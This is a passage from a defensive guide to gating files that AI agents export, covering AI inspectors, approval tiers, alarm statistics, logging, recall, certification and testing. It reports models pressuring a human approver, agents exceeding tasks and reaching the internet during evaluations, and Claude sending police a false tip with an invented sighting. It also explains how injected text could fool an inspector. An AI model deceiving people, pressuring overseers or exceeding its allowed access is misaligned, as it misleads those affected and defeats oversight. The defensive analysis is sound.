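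Digital Catapult describes the hardware in the NCSC's guidance as bespoke and too expensive for many businesses. The invoice company can instead put a small software verifier on a separate machine. This loses the protection against flaws in that machine's operating system but keeps most of the benefit of a simple check between the converter and the builder.

### AI models as inspectors

Fixed rules cannot check what a sentence means. Suppose the agent reads an invoice from a clinic and writes in its report that a named employee's medical costs explain a rise in spending. The sentence contains no password, bank number or forbidden word, and its format is valid. An AI model can flag that a finance manager should probably not have this information. It can also flag a patch that does something unrelated to the task, although AI code reviewers still miss many flaws.

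But the file can contain text aimed at the model, just as a patch can contain a comment aimed at its reviewer. For example, the report might include a claim that the employee has agreed to the disclosure. Isolation does not help with this kind of attack, because the model can run exactly as designed and still reach the wrong verdict.

The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark and give some idea of how repetition changes the risk. If every attempt had a separate 0.1% chance, as in the single-attempt result, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time:

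1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Repetition alone could therefore explain the rise to 5–6% that Anthropic reports after 100 adaptive attempts. By the same calculation, the risk with a limit of three attempts is about 0.3%. Like the limit on export volume, this limit has to apply across tasks, because three attempts a week add up to more than 100 in a year.

These figures measure attacks on agents, so the 0.1% figure cannot be used to estimate how often text in a file would trick an inspector into passing it. An attack on an agent succeeds when the agent takes a harmful action, whereas an attack on an inspector only has to change one answer from "refuse" to "pass". This could make an inspector easier to fool, especially since it has to weigh the file's contents. However, an inspector can expect every file to be hostile and has only one narrow question to answer, which could make it harder to fool.

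Claude Code's auto mode is somewhat closer to an inspector. It replaces some of the user's approvals with automatic ones, and Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before the agent carries it out. It misses the rest even though the agent is only exceeding its task, not deliberately attacking the checker. Anthropic accepts that any defence of this kind will miss some cases.

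The safest way to use an AI inspector is to let it block files but never exempt them from other checks. If a prompt injection in a file then causes the model to pass it, the gate is no weaker than it would have been without the model. But if the company uses the model to reduce human work, for example by sending a report to a person only when the model's verdict is uncertain, a successful injection also bypasses the human review. Using the model this way may still be reasonable for low-risk files that stay inside the company, because reviewing everything by hand takes a lot of staff time.

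The company should also give the model the report's text only after the gate has converted and verified the report, so that hidden text and invisible characters never reach the model. The model needs no tools, network access or memory of earlier files, and each file should get a new session for the same reason that other filters get a clean environment. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do this kind of inspection, which keeps cost and delay down.

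The model's answer can also let harmful text out. If the model writes a free-form explanation, it may quote an instruction from the report, and the next agent to read the explanation may follow it. Anthropic suggests having an agent that reads untrusted material return structured facts instead of raw text. The invoice gate can accept only "pass", or "refuse" with one of a few reason codes and a paragraph number, and treat any other answer as a failed check. A person who wants to know more can look up the paragraph in quarantine.

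The inspector should receive no more secrets than it needs. If the model is given the library password and the suppliers' bank details to look for, it might reveal them in its answer when manipulated. An ordinary search program can look for exact strings without this risk. The model can then handle questions of meaning, for which it needs only a description of the reader and of the information that reader is allowed to have.

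## Approving releases and recalling bad ones

After the last check, the gate holds a file, a record of the results and sometimes a warning. The company has to decide in advance which files can leave automatically and which need a person's approval. It also needs a plan for when it discovers that a harmful file got through.

### Which files wait for a person

Logiq's *What is IMPEX?*, a supplier's guide to importing and exporting files between separated systems, describes a common arrangement in which low-risk transfers leave automatically if they meet every condition. Higher-risk exports, unusual formats and sensitive content may need independent review and formal authorisation. Logiq also notes that exported information can reach a wider audience and become harder to recall.

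Risk therefore depends on how completely fixed rules can check a file and on whether the company could get the file back. The invoice company might set these tiers:

| File | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CSV file | Automatic if every cell and total passes | Exact rules cover the whole file, which stays inside the company |
| Finance manager's report | Automatic if the AI inspector raises no concern, otherwise one approver | It contains free text, but the company can delete it from its own drive |
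| Patch to ordinary source files | One approver | Rules cannot judge the purpose of code |
| Patch that changes a build script or adds a package | Two approvers | It can affect the build server, which holds passwords |
| Supplier's version of the report | Two approvers | The company cannot make a supplier forget a price |
| Any file that fails a fixed rule | Refused | If the rule is wrong, the company should correct the rule |

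The approver should not be the person who requested the agent's work, who is usually waiting for the result. Logiq gives the decision to whoever owns the information and recommends naming in advance who can change a rule and who can approve an emergency exception.

Employees also need to know why the gate refused a file, what they can do about it and who can make an exception. Logiq warns that they otherwise start looking for an easier route. To tell the agent as little as possible, the gate can send the full explanation to the employee and only a fixed code to the agent. Some employees will paste the explanation into the agent's next prompt, so the limit on attempts is still necessary.

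### What the approver needs to see

In guard design, reliable human review means that a knowledgeable person examines the data before release, using a secure process that reveals any hidden content. According to Australian government guidance on cross-domain solutions, people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as the data becomes longer or arrives more often. Under the same guidance, approvers should also understand the information they vouch for, including how sensitive it is and whether it is suitable for release.

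Having an approver read the report in Word is therefore a weak check. The gate should display the rebuilt file in a plain viewer, next to a list of everything the filters removed or flagged. If they removed 400 invisible characters, the approver has a good reason to refuse the report, even though the cleaned version is harmless. For a table going to a supplier, the screen should show the recipient's name and highlight any figure that belongs to another supplier. The approval should apply only to the hash of the displayed file, so any later change cancels it.

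The agent's summary of its work needs a clear label saying that it is unverified. The agent should also have no way to contact the approver. KRDO, a US broadcaster, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI pressured a human approver during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The gate can instead fill in the approval request from its own records.

The right approver also depends on the file. Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts because most of its users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk. It did not expect office workers using Claude Cowork to do the same. It concluded that administrators should set a fixed boundary when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. At the invoice company, the finance manager can judge whether a supplier should see a price, but probably not whether a build script is safe.

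### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each one. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent could work largely without asking, which cut prompts by 84%. The automatic mode mentioned earlier, which catches about 83% of overeager actions, came later.

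All these figures concern an agent's proposed actions, so they don't show how often people would approve a bad export. Someone reviewing a finished file may have more time and less to gain from a quick answer.

Even for actions, the 93% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have approved 99% of them. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be less careful, or they may have learned when to step in. Anthropic's observation that users pay less attention as they see more prompts is better evidence of fatigue.

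The sandbox result is the most useful for an export gate. The sandbox made many prompts unnecessary, and exact rules for files can do the same.

### Why most alarms are false

The invoice company exports so few files that a person could read them all. A large company with many agents would export too many files for that, so its reviewers would mainly see those that raised an alarm. Suppose its agents export 1,000 files a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. The gate raises an alarm for 95% of malicious files and 2% of harmless ones. These rates are invented but not unusually bad for a detector.

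- Malicious files: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a day
- True alarms: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 a day, or one every ten or eleven days
- False alarms: 999.9 × 0.02 ≈ 20 a day
- Share of alarms that are true: 0.095 ÷ 20.095 ≈ 0.5%

Reviewers see about 210 false alarms for every true one. Checking them takes more than three hours a day at ten minutes each, and a reviewer who released every flagged file without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time. After a few weeks, many reviewers would expect the next alarm to be false.

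The reviewer's attention then matters more than the detector's accuracy. Over a year, the company's agents produce about 36.5 malicious files. A file gets out if the detector misses it or the reviewer wrongly approves it. If a tired reviewer recognises only half of the true alarms, the number released is:

36.5 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 19

A detector that catches 99% would reduce this only to about 18. With the original detector, a reviewer who recognised 90% of true alarms would reduce it to about five. A company with money for one improvement should therefore first consider whether its reviewers have enough time for each alarm.

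### Comparing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the same example, one at a time. It assumes that malicious files remain one in 10,000 throughout.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Share of alarms that are true | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 20 | 0.5% | None |
| Fewer exports: 200 a day | 4 | 0.5% | More time for each alarm |
| Narrower formats: 0.2% false alarms | 2 | 4.5% | More time, and alarms that deserve attention |
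| Sampling: a person also reads 1% of files with no alarm | 30 | 0.5% | Finds common mistakes that the gate misses |
| Two-person release for every alarm | 40 | 0.5% | A second chance to notice a bad file |
| Delay: every file waits a day | 20 | 0.5% | Time for new information to arrive |

Narrower formats help most in this example, although a company would have to measure how much they reduce its own false alarms. A detector has little to flag by mistake in a CSV file with three fixed columns, while a long report contains many harmless sentences that look suspicious. However, some staff will lose features they want.

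A company can reduce exports by releasing only finished work instead of every draft. Packing ten files into one archive does not reduce the work of inspecting them. If an attacker keeps sending one malicious file every ten days however many files are exported, fewer exports would also raise the share of alarms that are true to about 2.3%. Fewer exports and narrower formats together would leave about three alarms a week at the original rate of malicious files.

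Sampling is poor at catching rare attacks. The detector misses one malicious file about every 200 days, so a 1% sample would include a missed file about every 55 years. Sampling works better for common mistakes. If 1% of the released files contained an unnecessary bank account number, a sample of ten files a day would include one about every ten days. Sampling the alarms would be dangerous, because a reviewer who read a quarter of them and released the rest would release three-quarters of the malicious files the detector had caught.

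Two-person release works only if the second person judges the file separately. If each reviewer independently recognises half of the true alarms, together they recognise 75%, and the number of malicious files released falls from about 19 a year to about 10. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the number hardly changes. Reviewing every alarm twice also doubles the work, which may make both people less attentive. The company should use this method only for files it cannot recall, and hide each reviewer's decision from the other.

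Delaying a file's release helps if evidence against it appears during the wait, such as another file from the same task failing a check or a malware scanner update that detects the file. The gate needs to run its checks again at the end of the wait, since otherwise the new signatures won't be applied to the file. A one-day wait is acceptable for a monthly spending report but not for an urgent bug fix.

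### Logs that can answer a question months later

Some bad files will still get out, and the company then has to find out what else the same fault affected. Logiq recommends recording who requested and approved each transfer, what moved and when, where it went, which checks the gate applied and any exceptions. For an agent, the log should also identify the task and the files the agent read. A signed provenance record contains some of this information for a patch, but the log has to cover every file, including those the gate blocked.

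Suppose the invoice company learns in December that an invoice it received in November contained hidden instructions. With a complete log, the company can list every task that read the invoice and every file those tasks exported. If the log contains only file names and times, someone has to work out the connections by hand and may miss some.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how hard they can be to find. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations and stopped all such evaluations after finding that Claude may have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because Claude could have had internet access. The earliest incident it found dated from April. An AI agent did the searching and missed a further set of transcripts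 with internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained another incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts.

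The first scan flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts, close to the 2% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, although the scan searched for internet access rather than harm. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but both stages could still have missed others. A log that reliably recorded whether each task had internet access would have made the first scan much simpler.

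The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not investigate a similar one. The gate should also keep a copy of each released file, because rescanning it with new signatures requires the file itself and not just its hash. This archive will contain sensitive material, so it needs strict access controls. The agents should not be able to search the archive or change the log.

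### Stopping, withdrawing and warning

When the gate detects an attack, it should end the task as well as block the file. Anthropic now runs a classifier during its evaluations to look for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An export gate can do the same and quarantine any other files from that task. Otherwise, the agent's report may be released automatically while reviewers are still studying the bad patch.

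If the bad file has already left, the company can use the log to find its recipients. What it can undo depends on what they have done with the file:

| Bad release | What the company can do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Patch already in use | Restore the last good version, rebuild the affected machines and replace their passwords | Anything the program sent out while it ran |
| Wrong totals in the accounting system | Delete the rows and load a corrected file | Payments that recipients refuse to return |
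| Report with employees' medical details | Delete it from the shared drive and the assistant's search index | What people have read or copied |
| File containing the library password | Change the password | Downloads and uploads made before the change |
| Table with another supplier's prices | Ask the supplier to delete it | The supplier's knowledge of the prices |
| Malicious package in a public library | Ask the library to remove it | Installations that have already happened, as with the Mythos 5 package |

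Approvers should spend more time on information that stays sensitive after a leak, such as the company's price history, than on passwords, which the company can replace to make the leaked copies useless. The company can also send suppliers a link to a document on its own server instead of emailing the file. It can then withdraw the document if nobody has opened it, or see who has, but it cannot remove downloaded copies.

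Recipients need to know quickly which file is bad, when they received it, what it may have done and how to respond. The warning should include the file's hash so they can find renamed copies, but leave out any hidden instructions the file contains. The company should send the first warning before it finishes investigating, because recipients may be able to stop harm that the company cannot.

### A false tip to the police

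In one 2026 case, neither the sender nor the recipient noticed a bad submission for more than two months. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages as part of an automated test. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through its form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's false claim that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The website contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms, and lists of forbidden actions usually have gaps like this.

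The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached the centre that vets tips. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems.

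Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases the company disclosed had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but mostly because the police website's spam filter stopped it. If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead before anyone warned them. The police said that their safeguards did not make the incident less serious, because an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder.

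Slow detection also leaves more files to recheck. In the earlier example of 1,000 exports a day, the company would have about 1,000 files to recheck if it found a fault the next day, and 72,000 if it took 72 days. By then, many recipients would already have used the files. Comparing what each agent submitted with what its task required every day could shorten the delay considerably. After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

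## Testing and certifying the gate

The invoice company needs evidence that its gate works before anyone relies on it. Governments have formal procedures for collecting such evidence about cross-domain solutions. These procedures differ in who does the testing and what an approval permits, and most examine a product more closely than the rules a customer later gives it.

### Laboratory and site approval in the United States

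The NSA office behind Raise the Bar also oversees the US government's testing programme. Its requirements cover every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and, according to the NSA, every one that companies sell for export.

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) explains the process from the Defense Department's side. A laboratory certified by the office first tests the product. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. After a change, a "delta" assessment covers everything that differs from the last tested version, and a "regression" assessment covers fixes for problems found earlier. Adam also lists separate tests for rule sets and for single components of a filter pipeline.

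The Defense Department may connect a product to its classified networks only if it is on an approved list called the baseline. Each installation still needs its own authorisation. Assessors test the product again where it will run, or at the depot where staff configure it, and officials then judge the remaining risk. A running system needs regular patches, compliance visits and a new accreditation every year. The most secret networks may follow a different process.

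Adam expects a new cross-domain solution to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, so he recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible. These figures cover development as well as assessment.

In February 2024, Adam cited version 4.1 of the requirements, dated July 2022. The office updates them every year, so a newer version may have replaced it. The requirements and test procedures are on government networks closed to the public. Outsiders can read NIST's controls on the four filter properties, but they cannot check how strictly the laboratories test those properties or how often products fail.

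### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes a security target, which lists the threats the product addresses, its security functions and assumptions about its operating environment. An accredited laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. Developers can choose their own claims, but some follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product that makes competing products easier to compare.

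The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined those claims, not how many attacks the product stops.

Everfox Data Guard 4.0.0.2, a guard that runs on ordinary servers, received an EAL4+ certificate in January 2026. The evaluation lasted from 15 January to 28 October 2025, according to the *Rapporto di Certificazione* (2026) from Italy's cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale. The laboratory examined the design, the source code, the manuals and Everfox's working procedures. Everfox had run five test cases by hand. One only put the product into the right configuration, and another confirmed that the guard enforces its rules on data flows.

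The laboratory added three tests of its own, which confirmed that a disabled user cannot log in, that remote login works only after someone configures it, and that new users and their passwords work as intended. It also searched for vulnerabilities and found none that could be exploited by an attacker of "enhanced basic" ability, the second-lowest of the standard's four attacker levels.

These tests could not measure how well the guard catches malicious documents, because customers write the filter rules themselves in a programming language called Lua. The certified version blocks everything until a customer writes a rule, but that rule could let everything through. The plus sign in EAL4+ refers to Everfox's procedures for handling reported flaws, and the product follows no protection profile.

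The certificate also depends on assumptions about the customer. The administrators must be competent and trustworthy, the guard must run on dedicated hardware in a controlled room, and its clock must be reliable. If the invoice company ran the guard on a shared server that any developer could change, the certificate would not apply.

### Why a diode can reach the highest level

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out the developer's case that the diode meets EAL7+. The case rests on only two functional requirements, which together allow information to flow from the sending side to the receiving side but never back.

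The diode turns incoming light into an electrical signal, then back into light for the receiving network. The output has no part that can convert light into a signal, so no data can travel back. The device contains no software, memory or settings for an attacker to change. At EAL7, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, and the laboratory must test the functions completely instead of testing a sample, as it does at EAL4.

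Even so, the claim holds only if the diodes are the only link between the two networks, the premises are as secure as the stricter network requires, and nobody on the receiving network can control the power supply. If an attacker there could switch the diode off and on, the connection on the sending side would drop and return, and that pattern could carry a message backwards. On the invoice company's export path, the message would go to the agent.

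A filter for Word documents could not be evaluated the same way. Its security target would have to define which documents are harmful, and its parser would have to handle anything a hostile file might contain. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that high assurance becomes harder to establish as components become more complex. The diode avoids this problem by passing on data without interpreting it.

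A certificate may also cover only part of a working system. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, a Danish company, announced that its diode had been recertified at EAL7+ after the German laboratory TÜViT evaluated it. The certificate applies to the hardware platform, so the programs that send files into a diode and reassemble them on the other side need separate checks.

A designer can apply the same principle without a diode by making the gate depend on parts small enough to examine completely. In the invoice gate, these parts are the verifier for the simple intermediate format and the program that compares hashes before release. Both are short enough for a second programmer to read line by line.

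### A statement of risk in the United Kingdom

In 2021 the NCSC chose Principles-Based Assurance, in which assessors break each security principle into specific claims about the product, then gather evidence for or against each one. *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* explains that an unproved claim becomes a risk for the product's users to manage. If an approved laboratory has validated the evidence, the NCSC issues a certificate confirming that the assessment followed the proper process.

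The NCSC applies this method in its Cyber Resilience Testing service. Developers can assess their own products or pay for an independent audit, according to the NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)*. NCC Group was one of three accredited laboratories when the scheme launched (NCC Group, 2025), and there were later four, according to Infinum's *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*.

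Version 1.0 of the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (April 2025) does not cover how well a product performs its intended function. A virus scanner could get a good report for careful engineering and prompt updates and still miss half the malware it scans. The standard also assumes a commodity threat, roughly attackers with widely available tools. The NCSC's 2026 cross-domain guidance is for organisations that expect much more capable attackers, so a good report leaves most of the threat they face unexamined.

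The NCSC's 13 older cross-domain principles cover protection against particular attacks, and Digital Watch reports that they will stay in Principles-Based Assurance for the medium term.

Cyber Resilience Testing is still relevant to a gate because several of its claims concern weaknesses that attackers have exploited in inspection software. It requires developers to identify every third-party component, test updates to those components and tell customers about serious incidents. A GitLab customer with a list of those components could have learned that the product passed pictures to ExifTool.

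NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes one assessment of an Acubed cross-domain product. The assessment took several months and did not end in a pass or fail. Acubed had never written down much of the reasoning behind the product's security in a form that customers could judge, and its engineers at first resisted doing so. NCC Group, the laboratory involved, wrote this account to promote its services and did not include the findings.

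### Components and owners in Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate runs a high-assurance evaluation programme, but thinks an entire cross-domain solution is unlikely to go through it. The Directorate encourages organisations to use evaluated components, such as diodes, and to assess the complete system themselves.

Under its guidance, last updated in October 2021, the owner first develops a threat model and reviews the design, then writes a test plan, looks for vulnerabilities and carries out hands-on tests. The owner fixes what it can and works out the remaining risk, which an authorising officer formally accepts. The cycle repeats when the system or the threats change. Some of the detailed controls and design patterns are available only on request.

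New Zealand relies partly on the Australian programme. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) recommends products that have completed a high-assurance evaluation and refers agencies to Australia's list of evaluated products, which it warns is incomplete. Agencies that design a cross-domain solution for confidential or secret systems must consult GCSB and follow its directions.

| Regime | Who tests | What approval means | Published time or cost |
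|---|---|---|---|
| US Raise the Bar | Certified laboratory, then assessors at the site | An approved product may run at one approved site | At least two to five years and millions of dollars for a new product, including development |
| Common Criteria | Accredited laboratory, supervised by a national body | One version meets the developer's stated claims | About nine months for Everfox's evaluation, and a year until the certificate |
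| UK Principles-Based Assurance | The developer or an approved laboratory | The evidence and remaining risks are on record | Several months for Acubed's product |
| Australian assessment | The Directorate's programme for components, the owner for the system | A named officer accepts the remaining risk | No standard figure in the guidance |

### How far an approval carries

An approval covers a stated version, configuration and use. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "one size fits all" among the common misconceptions about cross-domain solutions. An organisation can reuse components, but the risk assessment for one deployment does not automatically transfer to another. A new use may also weaken the original system.

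Suppose the invoice company tests its gate thoroughly for the three-column CSV file, and a year later the sales department starts using the gate to send customer lists to a marketing agency. The scanner and hash checks work as before. But the lists include names and comments, which can contain almost anything, and the recipient is now outside the company. Nobody has tested the gate for free text or outside recipients.

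Approval and recognition can vary even for a single product. NATO's catalogue entry *Everfox Data Guard 780* lists official approval for NATO RESTRICTED, the alliance's lowest classification. NATO does not prohibit use up to NATO SECRET, but such use depends on the surroundings and a risk analysis. Members of a European agreement recognise the Everfox certificate up to EAL4, while members of the wider international arrangement recognise it only up to EAL2, plus the procedures for fixing flaws.

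Software updates cause a more frequent problem. The certified build of Everfox Data Guard dates from November 2024, so it was more than 14 months old when the certificate was issued. sec-certs' *Everfox Data Guard v4.0.0.2* lists the certificate as valid until January 2031. The Italian agency advises customers to watch for new vulnerabilities and to check whether any security update has been evaluated. A customer may therefore have to choose between the certified version and a patched one. If the flaw is exploitable, the patched version is usually the better choice, as long as the customer tests it before use.

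Checking which version is installed can also be confusing. The certified product still displays the name "Forcepoint Data Guard" because Everfox had not finished renaming it.

### Whether certification is worth the cost

An outside laboratory can examine source code and development procedures that a customer never sees, and ask questions the developer has not considered. Few companies could do this for every filter they buy, so a shared evaluation saves a lot of repeated work.

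Suppliers complain that this scrutiny is expensive. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicts that the requirements will affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and that some vendors will leave the market. Owl has little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks, because it supports the requirements overall and sells the one-way hardware it considers essential for meeting them.

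A smaller market can also reduce security, because a customer choosing from only a few certified products may end up with two filters that share a parsing library.

Keeping an assessment current adds to the cost. *Assurance by Principle* (2024), from the UK research institute RISCS, says it is difficult to decide whether the British scheme should require developers to maintain their documentation, because a requirement would probably discourage companies from joining at first. But a report that nobody maintains becomes less useful with every release. The American system keeps assessments current through delta assessments and yearly accreditation, which the customer or developer pays for.

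Sharing one gate can spread the expense. Adam describes strong pressure from US officials to move agencies from local installations to shared services, to reduce long-term costs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a shared system has more connections to attack and may become too complex to assess well.

Certification therefore best suits parts that do one fixed job for years, such as a diode or a verifier. It suits malware scanners less well because they change every week. The invoice company has no legal duty to use a certified product, but it should favour suppliers that can show an independent report, read what the report excludes, and spend most of its testing budget on its own rules.

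### Whether these regimes cover agent output

Neither the published British standard for Cyber Resilience Testing nor the Everfox certification report contains claims specific to files written by AI agents. The NCSC's 2026 guidance applies to data flows in general, and Digital Watch's summary mentions AI only as an aid to attackers searching for weaknesses. The American requirements are restricted, so it is not publicly known whether they address agents.

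Much of the existing testing still applies. Adam includes transfers from one machine to another among the ordinary uses of a cross-domain solution, and a filter can check a Word document whether a person or an agent wrote it. A company could use the Australian sequence for an agent's gate by adding the agent to the threat model as a possible attacker on the high side.

But a certificate for a general guard would leave out many of the risks specific to agents. An agent can submit a hundred versions of one report, spread a secret over several files or write instructions for the next agent to obey. The company has to add its own tests for these.

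### Building the set of test files

The company can start with the release table. For each rule, it makes at least one file that breaks only that rule. If a test report contained both a macro and the library password, the gate could refuse it even with one of the two filters switched off.

The test set needs harmless stand-ins for real payloads. A made-up password placed in the sandbox can show whether secrets get out, in plain text or in common encodings. A small program that only writes a line to a log can show whether a receiving program ran something it should not have.

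The company should also switch off one filter at a time and send the same files again. Suppose two scanners each miss ten of 100 bad files when run alone. If they failed independently, only about one file would get past both. If nine did, that would suggest the scanners share a weakness, even if their vendors say otherwise.

Testing needs harmless files just as much as bad ones, because a gate that refuses everything would pass every test with bad files. The company can use old reports and patches that staff prepared by hand. The gate should release them with every figure unchanged. Difficult cases, such as a credit note with a minus sign or a supplier whose name contains an unusual character, deserve extra attention.

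### Breaking filters and skipping steps

Some tests need no statistics because a single failed test reveals a design fault. The testers crash each filter during a scan, fill its storage, delay its response and make it return an empty result. The gate should hold the file every time. With five filters and four kinds of failure there are 20 such tests, and a script can repeat them after every update. Testing failures in two filters at once adds another 160 combinations, few enough for a script to run overnight.

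Other tests try to get a file released without all its checks:

- A tester changes a file after its last scan, or changes only its name or type.
- A tester attaches the valid record of a harmless file to a different file, or reuses an old approval.
- A program with the agent's permissions tries to write to every later storage area and to the shared drive.
- An administrator tries to open a route around the filters without a second person's approval.

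For each attempt, the testers check that the gate refused the file and that the log recorded why. They also need to confirm that the alert reached a person. If it went to a former employee's mailbox, the alert failed, even if the software worked.

### What 300 tests without a miss show

The other tests produce a rate. If a gate misses a share *p* of a certain population of harmful files, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent samples is:

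(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A gate with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance, just under 5%, of getting through 300 tests without a miss. If a gate does get through 300 tests without a miss, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For larger numbers of tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

| Test result | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
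|---|---|
| No misses in 10 tests | 26% |
| No misses in 59 tests | 5% |
| No misses in 300 tests | 1% |
| One miss in 300 tests | 1.6% |
| No misses in 3,000 tests | 0.1% |

The same calculation works for false alarms. If the gate correctly releases 100 old reports, it probably refuses fewer than 3% of reports like them.

The 1% limit holds only if the 300 files are independent tests. If they are 30 versions of each of ten attacks, and the gate always treats all versions of one attack alike, the company has run only ten independent tests and its limit is 26%.

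A total can also hide a gap, as in AV-Comparatives' test of Deep CDR. If only 50 of the files contain hidden instructions, even a perfect score can only rule out a miss rate above about 6% for that type of attack. The company should therefore report each type of attack separately and add tests where a miss would do the most harm.

A gate with a 1% miss rate would let through at least one of 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. The limit on submissions therefore needs its own test, which should include attempts that the agent spreads over several tasks.

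Even 3,000 clean results describe only attacks like those in the test set.

### Testers who adapt

To learn about new attacks, the company needs testers who adapt their methods to what they see. For example, Munirathinam's adapted prompt injections exposed a weakness in his detector that a fixed set of files would not have revealed.

The testers should know the design, the release table and the names of the products. Real attackers may know less, but the company can't count on that. The testers try to get a harmless marker to the receiving program, or a made-up secret to someone who can decode it. Both people and AI agents can be useful testers. People may notice that a busy approver signs off on files without checking them on a Friday afternoon, while an agent can try thousands of small variations on a file.

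The company can run the exercise in two stages. In the first, the testers have unlimited attempts and see every filter's full response, which helps them find as many weaknesses as possible. In the second, they work under the real limits and see only the fixed codes that the agent would get. A weakness they can exploit in both stages needs fixing first. One they can exploit only with unlimited attempts also needs fixing, because the limits might fail.

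The results of such an exercise can't be used to calculate a miss rate. If three testers try to get past the gate for two weeks and fail, the company knows only that three people with their skills did not succeed in that time. It should record their skills, their tools and the approaches they tried, so that the next team can try different ones. It should also keep some test files secret from the people who tune the filters, who might otherwise write rules that recognise the tests.

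Tests in which an agent tries to break out need a safe environment, because a misconfigured test can reach real companies, as the exercises of July 2026 did. The US office has separate requirements (version 1.1, January 2022) for isolating the networks where people develop and test cross-domain solutions. The invoice company should test a complete copy of its gate on machines without internet access, with copies of the accounting system and the build server as recipients. Before the agent starts, a person should try to reach the internet from every machine.

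The company then needs a routine for retesting, and it can base a simple one on the American categories. A new file format or recipient calls for a full test. A new scanner version calls for tests of whatever changed and a rerun of every attack that has ever succeeded. Between updates, the gate can automatically test itself every morning with one known-bad file of each type and stop all exports if any gets through.
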